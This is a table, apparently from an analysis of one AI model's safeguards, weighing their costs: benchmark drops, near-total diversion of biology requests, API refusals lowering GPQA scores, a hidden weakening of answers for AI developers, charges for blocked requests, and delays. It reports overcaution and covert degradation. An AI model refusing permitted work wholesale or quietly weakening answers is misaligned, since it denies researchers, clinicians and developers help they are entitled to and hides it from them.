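| Command-line work, June | 88.0% to 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Developers whose tasks resemble security work | Moderately. Chance could explain much of the difference |
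| Fault diagnosis, from July | 69.67% to 50.33% on Mercor's test | Software engineers | Fairly well, but from one outside tester on one benchmark |
| Biology and chemistry, June to August | Almost all biology requests diverted | Researchers, clinicians, teachers and students | The diversion is well established; the harm to their work is not |
| Professional biology, since August | A large share of dual-use requests diverted | Virologists, toxicologists and drug designers without verified access | The policy is public; the rate for each group is unknown |
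| Refusals through the API without a fallback | 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond | Companies that had not configured a fallback | Well, from an independent tester |
| Hidden weakening of answers, June | About 0.03% of traffic | AI developers, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | Poorly. The only estimate is Anthropic's, and users could not see the effect |
| Charges for blocked requests | Depends on the request and the classifier | Mainly users in biology and AI development | The rules are public; the total is unknown |
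| Retention of data for 30 days | All business traffic at launch | Business customers, and buyers who wanted independent tests | Well |
| Computing and waiting time | No figure published | Anthropic and its users | Unknown |
| Staff moved to safeguards | Twice as many people on cybersecurity safeguards | Anthropic, and users waiting for other work | Poorly. Only the proportion is public |
| Time to release | Probably negative, by weeks or months | Other users gained time while biologists waited | Moderately. The estimate is Anthropic's, but the August date supports it |
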